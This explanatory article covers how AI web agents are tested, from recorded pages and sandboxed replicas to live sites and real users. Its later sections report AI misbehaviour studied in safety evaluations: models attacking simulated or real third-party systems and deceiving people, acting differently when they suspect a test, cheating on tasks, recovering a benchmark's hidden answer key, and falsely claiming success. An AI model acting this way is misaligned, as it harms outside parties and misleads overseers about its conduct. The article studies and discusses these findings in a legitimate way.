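# Testing AI agents on live websites and real users versus testing them in sandboxed replicas

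## Ways to test an AI agent, from recorded pages to real users

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or calling tools, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can order groceries or reserve a hotel room, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps. Developers test agents before release to learn how often they succeed and how they fail, and many keep testing afterwards. They can test on saved web pages, working imitations of websites, the real sites, or requests from actual customers. A live test is one in which the agent acts on production websites or serves real users.

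Suppose a person asks an agent to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday at 7 p.m. The agent has to open the restaurant's booking page, pick the date, time and party size, enter a name and phone number, and press "Confirm". Most of these steps change nothing at the restaurant, but pressing "Confirm" leaves it with one fewer table to offer. That last step is a write action, meaning an action that changes something on a server, such as placing an order, making a booking or sending a message.

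### The parts of a test

A task consists of an instruction and a criterion for success. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the booking site and the database behind it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a web environment by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the state that follows each action. The state includes things the agent cannot see, such as the restaurant's full list of reservations. The agent receives only an observation, which may be a screenshot, the page's HTML, or a stripped-down outline of the page's buttons and text. It uses the instruction, the current observation and the history of the run to pick the next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps.

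The harness is the software that connects the model to a browser or tools and runs the test. It turns the page into something the model can read, carries out the click the model returns, and records the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which supplies the tasks and collects the grades. The word "harness" alone covers both.

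An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. On the 306 test tasks of *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of imitation websites, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 26.9% with a harness that showed it screenshots and took back browser actions such as mouse clicks. The same model solved 79.7% in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with browser tools added. The older GPT-4.1 did better with the screenshot harness, solving 26.4% of the tasks against 1.0% in OpenCode. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, depending on how the harness carried its earlier work forward. But on the *WebHarbor* tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% and 83.0% in the two harnesses, so a tester can't predict how large the effect will be.

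A script, a state check, a person or another language model must then judge whether the agent succeeded. A script compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the task is to report when the restaurant closes, the script looks for "10 p.m." A state check inspects the environment instead of the agent's report, for example to see whether the database holds a reservation for four people on Friday at 7 p.m. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying it booked a flight when no reservation exists.

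People can judge open-ended tasks that a script can't, but they are slow and expensive, so many testers use a language model instead. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4V agreed with human judges on 85.3% of runs. For the same tasks, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher rate of disagreement with a human, 20 to 40%. The score can also depend on the choice of judge. On *WebHarbor*, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% when scripts checked the final answer and the site's state, and 90.7% when a model judged the same agent.

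The success rate is the share of tasks that the judge passes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, write it as

SR = (1/|T|) × Σ Score(t)

where T is now the set of tasks, |T| is their number, and Score(t) is 1 if the agent passed task t and 0 if it failed. An agent that passes 51 of 153 tasks has a success rate of 33.3%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of that figure is about 3.8 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between agents may be luck.

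The formula involves two choices, one of which is which tasks to count. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and a website blocks it on another 20, its success rate is 60% when the blocked tasks count as failures and 75% when the tester drops them. The live-site scores in *WebHarbor* exclude invalid trials, such as those that ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots.

The other is how to treat repeated attempts, since the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, with independent attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits coding tasks where a programmer can try three pieces of code and keep the one that works. It suits restaurant booking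 less well than pass^k does, because an agent that tries three times may make three reservations.

### One booking in five settings

Recorded pages are the most confined of the five. A person carries out the booking once on the real site while software saves every page. The harness then shows the agent one saved page at a time, together with the correct earlier steps, and the agent has to name the next action. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early set of this kind, with 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. The pages are real, clutter included, and the tester controls everything because nothing on them can change. But the agent cannot explore. If the person who made the recording chose the date first and the agent starts with the party size, the next page may not exist in the recording, and the agent fails even though its route would have worked. One wrong step fails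 the whole task. On tasks from websites it had seen in training, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right and completed 5.2% of tasks.

A replica is a working copy of a website or service that the tester runs separately from the original. In a copy of a restaurant booking site, for example, the tester adds invented tables and opening hours, and the agent can explore the site, choose the wrong date, go back and confirm a reservation. The reservation is saved in the replica's database, where a state check can find it, and the tester then resets the site to its starting state. WebArena (Zhou et al., 2023) used this method for 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. With the models available that year, the best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

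Replicas run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where actions are meant to have no effect outside it. But *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns that joining several kinds of test system can create a new path for commands or data to cross the boundary. For example, a copied booking site might still send text messages to real phone numbers. A more common problem is that the copy differs from the original, perhaps because it lacks the pop-up that hides the "Confirm" button on the real page. Replicas also need upkeep. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used WebArena-Verified, a later release of WebArena with audited tasks and reference answers. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of that release's 812 tasks because a required collection of Wikipedia pages would no longer download.

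In a read-only test on a live site, the agent visits the restaurant's booking page, and the task changes from "book a table" to "find out whether a table for four is free on Friday at 7 p.m." The layout, the pop-ups and the availability are all real. The tester still chooses the model, the harness and the wording, but no longer controls the environment. Another customer can take the last table between two runs, so the correct answer can change from "yes" to "no" within an hour. In the formal terms above, the agent's actions no longer determine the next state.

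In 2024, He and colleagues introduced WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites that became a model for later tests. They left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. Only 22.3% of the tasks had an answer that they considered stable even in the short term. *WebHarbor* reports that website changes had put 22% of the tasks out of date by 2026. Akkil and colleagues also found misleadingly worded tasks in WebVoyager, which told the agent to "book" a hotel when the testers often wanted it only to find one. An agent can pass such a task without showing that it would enter the right name or press "Confirm" just once.

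Failures on live sites are also harder to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure can come from the agent's own limits, a site that turns agents away, or a page that leaves out a needed fact, and that the result alone does not show which. In its example, a resort's rate page listed a nightly price but did not mention tax, so no agent could have told whether the stay fitted the budget. A restaurant page that does not mention deposits causes the same problem.

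A tester can test the booking itself on a live site by letting the agent fill in the real form and then blocking the request that "Confirm" would send, as Zhang and colleagues did for purchases, reservations and applications on 144 sites. The judge then checks that the captured request is for four people on Friday at 7 p.m., under the right name. Everything before the block is real, including the site's checks on the form and its defences against bots. But if the harness misses the request, the restaurant gets a fake booking. If the site reserves the table provisionally as soon as someone selects a time, the restaurant loses it for a few minutes even when the block works. The tester also never learns how the restaurant's server would have replied, so a booking for a slot that had just been taken would look like a success.

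In a test with real users, the developer releases the agent, or a trial version of it, and studies how it handles requests from people who actually want a table. Some of these requests are vague in ways no test author would have written ("somewhere nice, the four of us, Friday-ish"). The developer decides which version runs and for whom, for instance in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, or in a shadow test, where a new version processes real requests without its actions taking effect. But the developer doesn't control what users ask for, and nobody has prepared correct answers to their requests. Anthropic lists this lack of a reference for grading among the weaknesses of monitoring a product in use, and notes that user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems. If an agent books a table for two instead of four, the mistake may go unnoticed until four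 people arrive.

The testing methods differ in how much money, labor and time they need. A replica takes a lot of work to build but little to run again; in *WebHarbor*, a reset takes about seven seconds on average. Live sites need no building, but each run needs a fresh session, and the choice of harness can raise the cost several times over. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), running Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 live-site tasks cost $246 with one harness and $1,577 with another, for success rates of 36.7% and 40.0%. Zhang and colleagues paid between $0.11 and $7.51 per task in model fees, depending on the model, and also needed a person to complete every task once as a reference. Anthropic says A/B tests take days or weeks to show a statistically significant difference.

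The table compares the five settings. Realism here means how closely a test matches the conditions of use, which researchers call ecological validity.

| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Write actions | Cost | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Real pages, frozen; no exploring | Exact | None; the agent only names them | Recording once, then cheap | None while the test runs |
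| Replica | Working site with imitated content and behaviour | High, thanks to resets | Yes, on the copy | High to build, low to rerun | Low while the sandbox holds |
| Live site, reading only | Real site, but the task stops before the booking | Low; content and access change | None intended | Model fees and upkeep of tasks | Low; extra traffic for the site |
| Live site, final request blocked | Real up to the last request | Low, though records help later checking | Attempted, then stopped | Model fees, a human reference run and traffic monitoring | A real booking if the block fails |
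| Real users | Full, including the consequences | Very low; each request arises once | Yes, with real effects | Monitoring, and time to gather enough requests | Direct, for users and for the businesses they deal with |

### Two meanings of "live"

People who build benchmarks and people who run AI products use the words "live" and "online" differently. In research on web agents, the words normally mean that the agent being tested visits other people's websites. *WebRetriever* (2026) divides the field into offline benchmarks, which use synthetic sites or saved snapshots, and online benchmarks, which use the real web. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), is online in this sense. Its 300 tasks run on 136 websites that belong to others, but no customer is waiting for the results.

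Companies with an agent in service use the same term, "online evaluation", for evaluation on their own users. Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation*, a manual for monitoring software, uses it for the automatic scoring of an agent's production traffic. Langfuse, which makes similar tools, distinguishes in its *Evaluation Overview* between online evaluation, which is run on records of live use, and offline evaluation, which is run before a change ships.

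The two vocabularies can classify the same test differently. A company that runs its new agent through WebVoyager before a release is testing online in the researchers' sense and offline in the product team's. A bank that scores its support agent's conversations with customers is testing online in the product sense, even if the agent uses only the bank's own systems. Once the restaurant agent has customers, it is live in both senses, because a diner relies on it and it sends requests to a restaurant that may not know an agent is involved.

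## What makes a test realistic

Ecological validity is the match between test conditions and actual use. Testers care about it because it lets them apply their results outside the test. But a test can match actual use in some ways but not others, and two testers who both call their work realistic may be referring to different kinds of match.

The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Experimenters of his time sampled people carefully, then put all of them into one or two artificial situations. Brunswik thought they should sample situations just as carefully, and called this "representative design". In a 1944 study of how people judge size, an experimenter stopped a student at intervals during her ordinary days and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

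Psychologists dispute the meaning of "ecological validity." Brunswik used the term for how well a cue, such as the size of an image on the retina, indicates a fact about the world, such as the size of the object. Later writers used it more broadly, for how closely a laboratory experiment resembles life. Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, objected in 1998 that this was a misuse. Other critics find the newer meaning too vague, because a researcher who calls an experiment ecologically valid hasn't said which part of life it resembles. Calling an agent test realistic is vague in the same way, since the test may use realistic websites but unrealistic tasks, or run realistic tasks in an unusual browser.

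Brunswik's advice to sample situations has a direct consequence for benchmarks. Suppose an agent's success rate varies between sites with standard deviation σ, and a tester picks m sites at random and runs k tasks on each. The variance of the average score is then about

σ²/m + v/(mk)

where v is the variance between tasks on the same site. Adding tasks per site shrinks v/(mk) and leaves σ²/m as it was. Akkil and colleagues ran OpenAI's browsing agent Operator on 535 tasks from 15 categories of site, and its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. If σ were 20 points, a figure assumed here for illustration, the choice of 15 sites alone would leave a standard error of about 5 points. Someone who treated the 535 tasks as independent would calculate 2.

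### Other kinds of validity

A test has internal validity if what the tester changed caused the difference in results. If one agent runs from Virginia and another from Frankfurt, the Frankfurt agent has to deal with the cookie banners that European law requires, so a lower score may have nothing to do with how capable it is.

External validity is how far a result holds beyond the cases in the test, such as for other sites, languages or months. An agent that books tables on ten English-language sites may fail on Japanese ones. Ecological validity is narrower, because it concerns how well the test matches the conditions of actual use. If the agent's customers all live in Ohio, its failure on Japanese sites limits the test's external validity but doesn't make the test less realistic for them.

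A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it does. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks hardly needed a web agent. One was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model probably remembers from training. Although WebVoyager runs on live websites, an agent can pass such a task without using them.

### The argument for live testing

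The case for testing on live sites usually goes like this:

1. Users will send the agent to real websites.
2. Real websites have features that replicas lack, and those features affect whether the agent succeeds.
3. Live tests include those features.
4. So live scores predict success in use better than replica scores do.

Users will send a shopping or travel agent to real websites, but an agent that files expense claims works in a company's own software, and a copy of that software would be closer to actual use than any test on Amazon. Even on the public web, a test may allow the agent an unrealistic amount of freedom. WebVoyager gives the agent a starting site but lets it turn to other sites or a search engine when it gets stuck, whereas many employers would restrict it to an approved list of sites. Akkil and colleagues therefore name the site in each task and fail an agent that finishes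 somewhere else.

They also list features that simulated sites tend to lack. Visible ones include elaborate date pickers, range sliders, pop-ups, and pages that keep loading as the user scrolls. Others are in the code, such as frames that embed one page in another, components whose structure is sealed off from the rest of the page, and areas that the browser draws as a picture. An agent that reads only a page's HTML may miss a seating plan drawn this way.

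The evidence that these features affect success is weaker. Operator did poorly on Booking.com, and its completion times ranged from 29 to 1,370 seconds. These results fit the idea, but the tasks differed between sites as well as the interfaces, so neither result isolates the effect of a date picker. Akkil and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that on a calendar that moves a month at a time, booking a hotel stay eight months away takes more clicks than booking one next week. A cleaner experiment would add that calendar to a replica and change nothing else. Builders can do this, so the claim that replicas lack these features applies only to existing ones.

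The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that live tests include the features that matter. WebVoyager leaves out sites with logins or CAPTCHAs, and when Akkil and colleagues reworded its misleading "book a hotel" tasks to "find a hotel", the tasks still didn't test booking. A customer's agent often works inside an account with a saved address, a payment card and past orders, and the customer cares most about the steps that spend money. A logged-out, read-only test leaves out checkout, even though it uses the site's real date picker.

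A customer's own browser has months of cookies and a home internet address, while a test browser usually starts empty and often runs in a data centre, so a site that screens for bots may be more likely to challenge the test browser. How often that happens depends on the site and setup. If the finished product will also run in the developer's data centre, the empty browser may be the realistic one.

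Location matters for similar reasons. According to Akkil and colleagues, ESPN shows or hides whole sports and Amazon changes its language depending on where the visitor is, yet many published WebVoyager results don't state where the agent ran. They suggest running every agent from one country. This improves internal validity by making scores easier to compare, but it's a poor match for a product with customers in twenty countries. CAPTCHAs involve the same trade-off. Akkil and colleagues describe them as a realistic challenge but also want to minimise their effect on comparisons, which is reasonable for ranking agents but not for estimating how often customers will succeed.

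Suppose, though, that a live test had all the right features. It could still predict badly, because a single run samples one moment, one region and one version of each site. The expected squared error of a score as a prediction is

error² = bias² + variance

Imagine a replica that overstates success by 5 points, with a standard error of 2. Its typical error is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 points. A live test with no bias and a standard error of 6 has a typical error of 6, so the replica predicts slightly better. If the tester repeats the live test in four different weeks and regions, and the errors are independent, the standard error falls to 3 and the live test wins easily. More runs on the replica would never remove its 5 points. (If the tester only wants to know which of two agents is better, a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't matter.)

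A customer can't predict an agent's score just from knowing that the test used live sites. OpenAI reported that Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version. Both tests used live sites, but the tasks and the judging had changed, so the 18-point gap isn't a measure of noise.

Despite these objections, a live test predicts an agent's performance in real use better than a replica does if the live test includes the features that determine success, the replica lacks them, and the tester repeats the live test often enough to average out day-to-day variation.

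### Which features matter

The features a test must reproduce depend on what it is meant to measure. To test whether a restaurant-booking agent will pay a deposit without asking the customer, a plain page with a deposit notice and a "Pay" button may be enough, provided the agent treats the page as real. To test whether the agent can use a particular restaurant's booking calendar, the developer needs that calendar or a close copy.

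Anthropic used a deliberately crude replica in an alignment assessment published in September 2026. The assessment dealt with four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, but the replica was based on a separate incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The model received a security exercise that had no honest solution, and it could reach the goal only by attacking a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the result would depend on the model's willingness to attack and very little on its skill.

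None of the eight production models in the test attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that the test could provoke an attack, so the lack of attacks by the production models is some evidence that they were well behaved. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model's instructions said that it was in a cyber evaluation.

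Crudeness was a serious problem in another scenario from the same assessment. Anthropic built a simulated internet around a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to obtain a hidden piece of data, but the exercise had no permitted solution. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 committed one in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had taken the situation to be fake in some way. A language model had in fact written the messages from the supposed humans, and some may have read that way. Anthropic therefore can't say how much of Opus 5's 31% reflects a willingness to do harm and how much reflects a correct guess that there was nobody to harm.

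### Realism as the agent sees it

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it may be in a test. Psychologists have long had the same problem with human subjects, who guess what an experiment is about and behave accordingly. Martin Orne named the clues that subjects use "demand characteristics" in 1962. An imitation shop with three products, no reviews and a customer called Test User gives a model many such clues.

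Recent models often look for such clues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to a Chinese news report on the same work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

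A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. How much the 96% matters also depends on how often the model has the same thought in real use. If it did so 90% of the time, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from ordinary work, but at 5% the model could tell the two apart quite well and could behave differently in each.

Written reasoning can also fail to reveal that a model knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic now looks for undisclosed awareness by examining models' internal activity. Its judges found that the model had treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos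 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company published these percentages with little estimate of how the choices had changed. cheema distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance. An evaluation-invariant model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, so testers could tolerate any amount of awareness in it.

Current models don't reliably behave the same way when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.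 With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Both findings suggest that an obvious test makes a model look safer than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar moments of production use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or incorrect purpose for the evaluation shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong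 purpose for the evaluation.

These results may differ because the agents had different ideas about what was being tested. The sentence that peralice added announced a test and hinted at its purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that suspects its problem-solving is being tested may treat a restriction as part of the puzzle and look for a way around it. A visibly fake site could therefore make an agent seem safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the agent thinks the site is for.

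Testers would like to measure how real a test looks to a model before they rely on the test. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this is hard in principle. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in use requires data from use, which don't exist until the model is released. Validating an indirect measure, such as a probe of the model's internal activity, requires the same data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* partly avoids this problem by building tests from real conversations with an earlier model.

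### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In the four incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, models made a different error. They misjudged what was real or permitted outside the test. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models therefore reached the real internet, and two of the four decided it was simulated.

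For most of a long run, Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as an elaborate simulation. To test whether the model could recognise the internet as real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted only three pieces, about 1%, that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. So the model could recognise the real internet, but something about the long run biased how it interpreted the evidence.

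Using a method called resampling, Anthropic's investigators then edited the record of the run and let the model continue from a point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of them. Only an outright statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of continuations.

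An unreleased research model ran checks, deliberated at length and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. This belief affected its behaviour. In the original run it had eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It never backed off when the investigators wrote into its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and it always did when they wrote that the company was real.

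Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. After the investigators added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still acted against it in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. A prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model lacked information about permission, which a more realistic website would not have supplied.

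These findings rest on a handful of transcripts. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the internet, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. The difference between 11% and 88% in what Mythos 5 wrote, with no matching change in what it did, is therefore credible despite these limits.

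Anthropic suspects that training on simulations contributes to models mistaking real environments for simulated ones. Many of its training environments are simulated, so a model that is unsure may lean towards assuming it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly computer-use tasks, the model correctly recognised that the site or application was a mock-up and called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable for that reason. The worry is that agents will carry this habit over to real websites.

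Testers disagree about how far to discount bad behaviour when the model says that its surroundings are fake. Anthropic is cautious about its own simulated results for that reason, while UK AISI's researchers discount such behaviour less. They studied a separate incident with Mythos 5 from their own testing, for which the institute had deliberately left internet access on (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence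 of misalignment, whatever the model writes about simulations.

That advice seems right for agents that will work on the web. An agent that sometimes mistakes a real site for a mock-up will sometimes treat real people the way it treats simulated ones, so its conduct in an obvious simulation matters for real people too. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

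### Answers on the open web

An agent with access to the live web can also find the test's own answers. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions whose short answers take persistent browsing to find. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* that when several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together on these questions, they got the answer from material about the benchmark in 11 cases. Most of these answers had leaked through papers and blog posts. But in two runs, the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one, and recovered the protected answers from the benchmark's public materials.

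OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, treats the episode as a blow to the integrity of AI evaluation. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the model still got 8 right. The correction lowered its score only from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to its system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests.

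The episode matters more for construct validity. When a person asks an agent to trace an obscure fact in ordinary use, there is no answer key online, so the shortcut existed only because this was a test. In this respect, live access made the test less like real use, although it is supposed to do the opposite.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents to make results repeatable. *CAFE* (2026) explains that BrowseComp's live search service reflects realistic browsing, but it changes over time and testers can't see inside it. The fixed collection includes human-checked documents that support the answers, and "hard negatives", which look useful but don't contain the answer. It also keeps the agent away from answer keys elsewhere on the web.

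A fixed collection of documents also makes some experiments much cleaner. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares agents that use a search engine built over the documents with one that reads the same files using command-line tools. Because the documents stay the same, changes on the web can't affect the comparison. *CAFE* used the collection to track a small model through successive stages of training, as its share of exactly correct answers rose from 4.4% to 7.7%. A change in a live search service between stages could easily have hidden improvements of that size.

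An agent searching a collection that people assembled around the test questions never encounters a dead link, a paywall or search results full of advertisements, and the evidence it needs is there to be found. A researcher comparing two ways of searching can accept those limits, but a company about to release a research assistant still has to find out what the assistant does when the only good source is offline, and whether it tells the user that it couldn't find an answer.

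## How replicas of websites are built and checked

A fixed collection of documents is enough to test an agent that only reads, but an agent that books a table needs a site that responds to its actions. The calendar has to open, the form has to reject a party too large for the restaurant, and the reservation has to be there when the agent reloads the page. The builder of a replica has to copy the original's appearance, content and response to each action, as well as the logins and stored records that let a customer sign in and see her past bookings.

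A replica can look like the original without behaving like it. Write s for a state of the real site, h(s) for the replica's version of that state, view(s) for what the agent sees, and T(s, a) for the state that follows action a. A prime marks the replica's own functions. The replica looks right if

view′(h(s)) ≈ view(s)

and behaves right if

T′(h(s), a) = h(T(s, a))

The second condition means that pressing "Confirm" on the replica produces the replica's version of what happens on the real site. A copy can meet the first condition on every page even if none of its buttons meet the second. No project can meet the second condition for all of Amazon, so each has to choose which pages and actions to cover.

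For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues took open-source software that working sites already use and filled it with data from real sites. This saved much of the work of building a replica, because the software was finished and its buttons already worked. But it produces a typical shop or forum, not a copy of a particular one. Later projects imitate specific sites using code written for the purpose.

### Starting every run from the same state

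In *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) copied 11 popular websites and wrote 112 tasks for them. One copy, OpenDining, imitates the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. An agent can search it by time and party size, then make or manage a reservation.

Seed data is the content a replica starts with. In REAL, it includes all prices, free restaurant tables and messages, and none of it changes between runs. REAL also fixes the dates and time zones. Without a fixed clock, a replica whose only free tables were on Friday 6 June would have none left to book by 7 June, and "this Friday" would mean a different date each week.

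REAL saves an agent's changes in the browser's local storage, which is space on the visitor's own machine that the browser sets aside for each website. A restaurant reservation, for example, survives a page reload, and clearing the storage resets the site. The replica is cheap to run because it needs no database server, but each visitor has a separate copy of the site, so another user can't take the last table before the agent books it.

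Testers can create conditions in REAL that they couldn't arrange on a live site, such as slow pages, or higher prices and failed driver searches in the copy of Uber. REAL also includes deliberately impossible tasks, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, to test whether the agent reports the problem or falsely claims success.

Agents in REAL start already logged in, and Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. They host the replicas on the public internet so testers don't have to set them up, but the agent's browser then needs an internet connection. A tester who wants a proper sandbox has to block every address except those of the replicas.

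WebHarbor's sites run offline, and each keeps its records in a single database file. Before a run, the harness copies a frozen seed file into place. The builders' instructions require the database file to match the seed byte for byte after a reset. A setup routine that runs a second time can break this match even if it adds no records, because it can still alter the file's internal bookkeeping. A restart without a reset has to keep the agent's changes, since a real shop keeps its orders when a server restarts.

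### Checking what the agent changed

A tester who can seed and reset the database can check success by comparing its contents before and after the run. For the restaurant task, the difference should be one new reservation with the right details.

A loose check passes the agent if the expected change is among the changes it made, so an agent asked to reserve one table would pass even if it reserved two. A strict check also requires that nothing else changed. *WebHarbor* uses strict checks. Its scripts reject changes to unrelated records, and an agent fails a read-only task if it changes anything. REAL checks a list of required conditions, so it would catch the second table only if the list covers it.

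Either check can catch an agent that wrongly believes it has finished. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to buy two items but put only one in the cart, checked out and stopped. The best model they tested in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 41% of the tasks.

An exact comparison can also reject correct work. If the expected phone number has no country code and the agent types one, the records differ, though a restaurant would still honour the booking. *WAREX* (2025), which ran agents on REAL, used the benchmark's model judge rather than its storage check, on the grounds that the judge was more accurate. On WebHarbor, the model judge passed more runs than the scripts did. The scripts may have rejected valid solutions, or the judge may have missed errors, and the pass rates alone don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

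*WebHarbor* reports that the scripts and the judge agreed on 87% to 99.6% of trials, depending on the agent, and treats this as evidence that the grading is reliable. The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, for two reasons. The 99.6% comes from GPT-4.1 in OpenCode, which solved about 1% of the tasks, and any two graders will agree about an agent that almost always fails. The team had also kept a task in the test set only if the scripts and a model judge agreed on most trial runs of it.

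It also matters where a replica stores the evidence that a task succeeded. REAL keeps this record in the browser that the agent controls, and some harness settings let the agent run its own code there. Such an agent could write a reservation directly into storage without using the form. WebHarbor instead keeps its starting snapshot and its log of page visits under an administrator account that the agent can't access.

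### From a list of tasks to a working site

WebHarbor starts with a set of tasks and builds each copy to support the pages, facts, actions and stored changes those tasks require. It uses WebVoyager's tasks and adds new ones for the sites in Online-Mind2Web. A language model proposed activities for the new tasks, and people revised them.

A coding agent then explores the real site in a browser and records its layout, addresses and controls. It builds a copy with a database and local images. Some of the images are downloaded from the original, which raises copyright and trademark questions. Next, the agent attempts every task on the copy. When it reaches a missing page or a form that doesn't save, it fixes the problem, resets the copy and starts the task again.

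Once the tasks work, the agent makes them harder to guess. If a search for an available table returns only one restaurant, the tested agent can pick it without reading anything. The instructions therefore call for at least five near misses per task, such as a restaurant with a table at 7 p.m. on Saturday, and allow at most half of the search results to fit the request. The agent also removes text that gives the answer away, then freezes the seed database.

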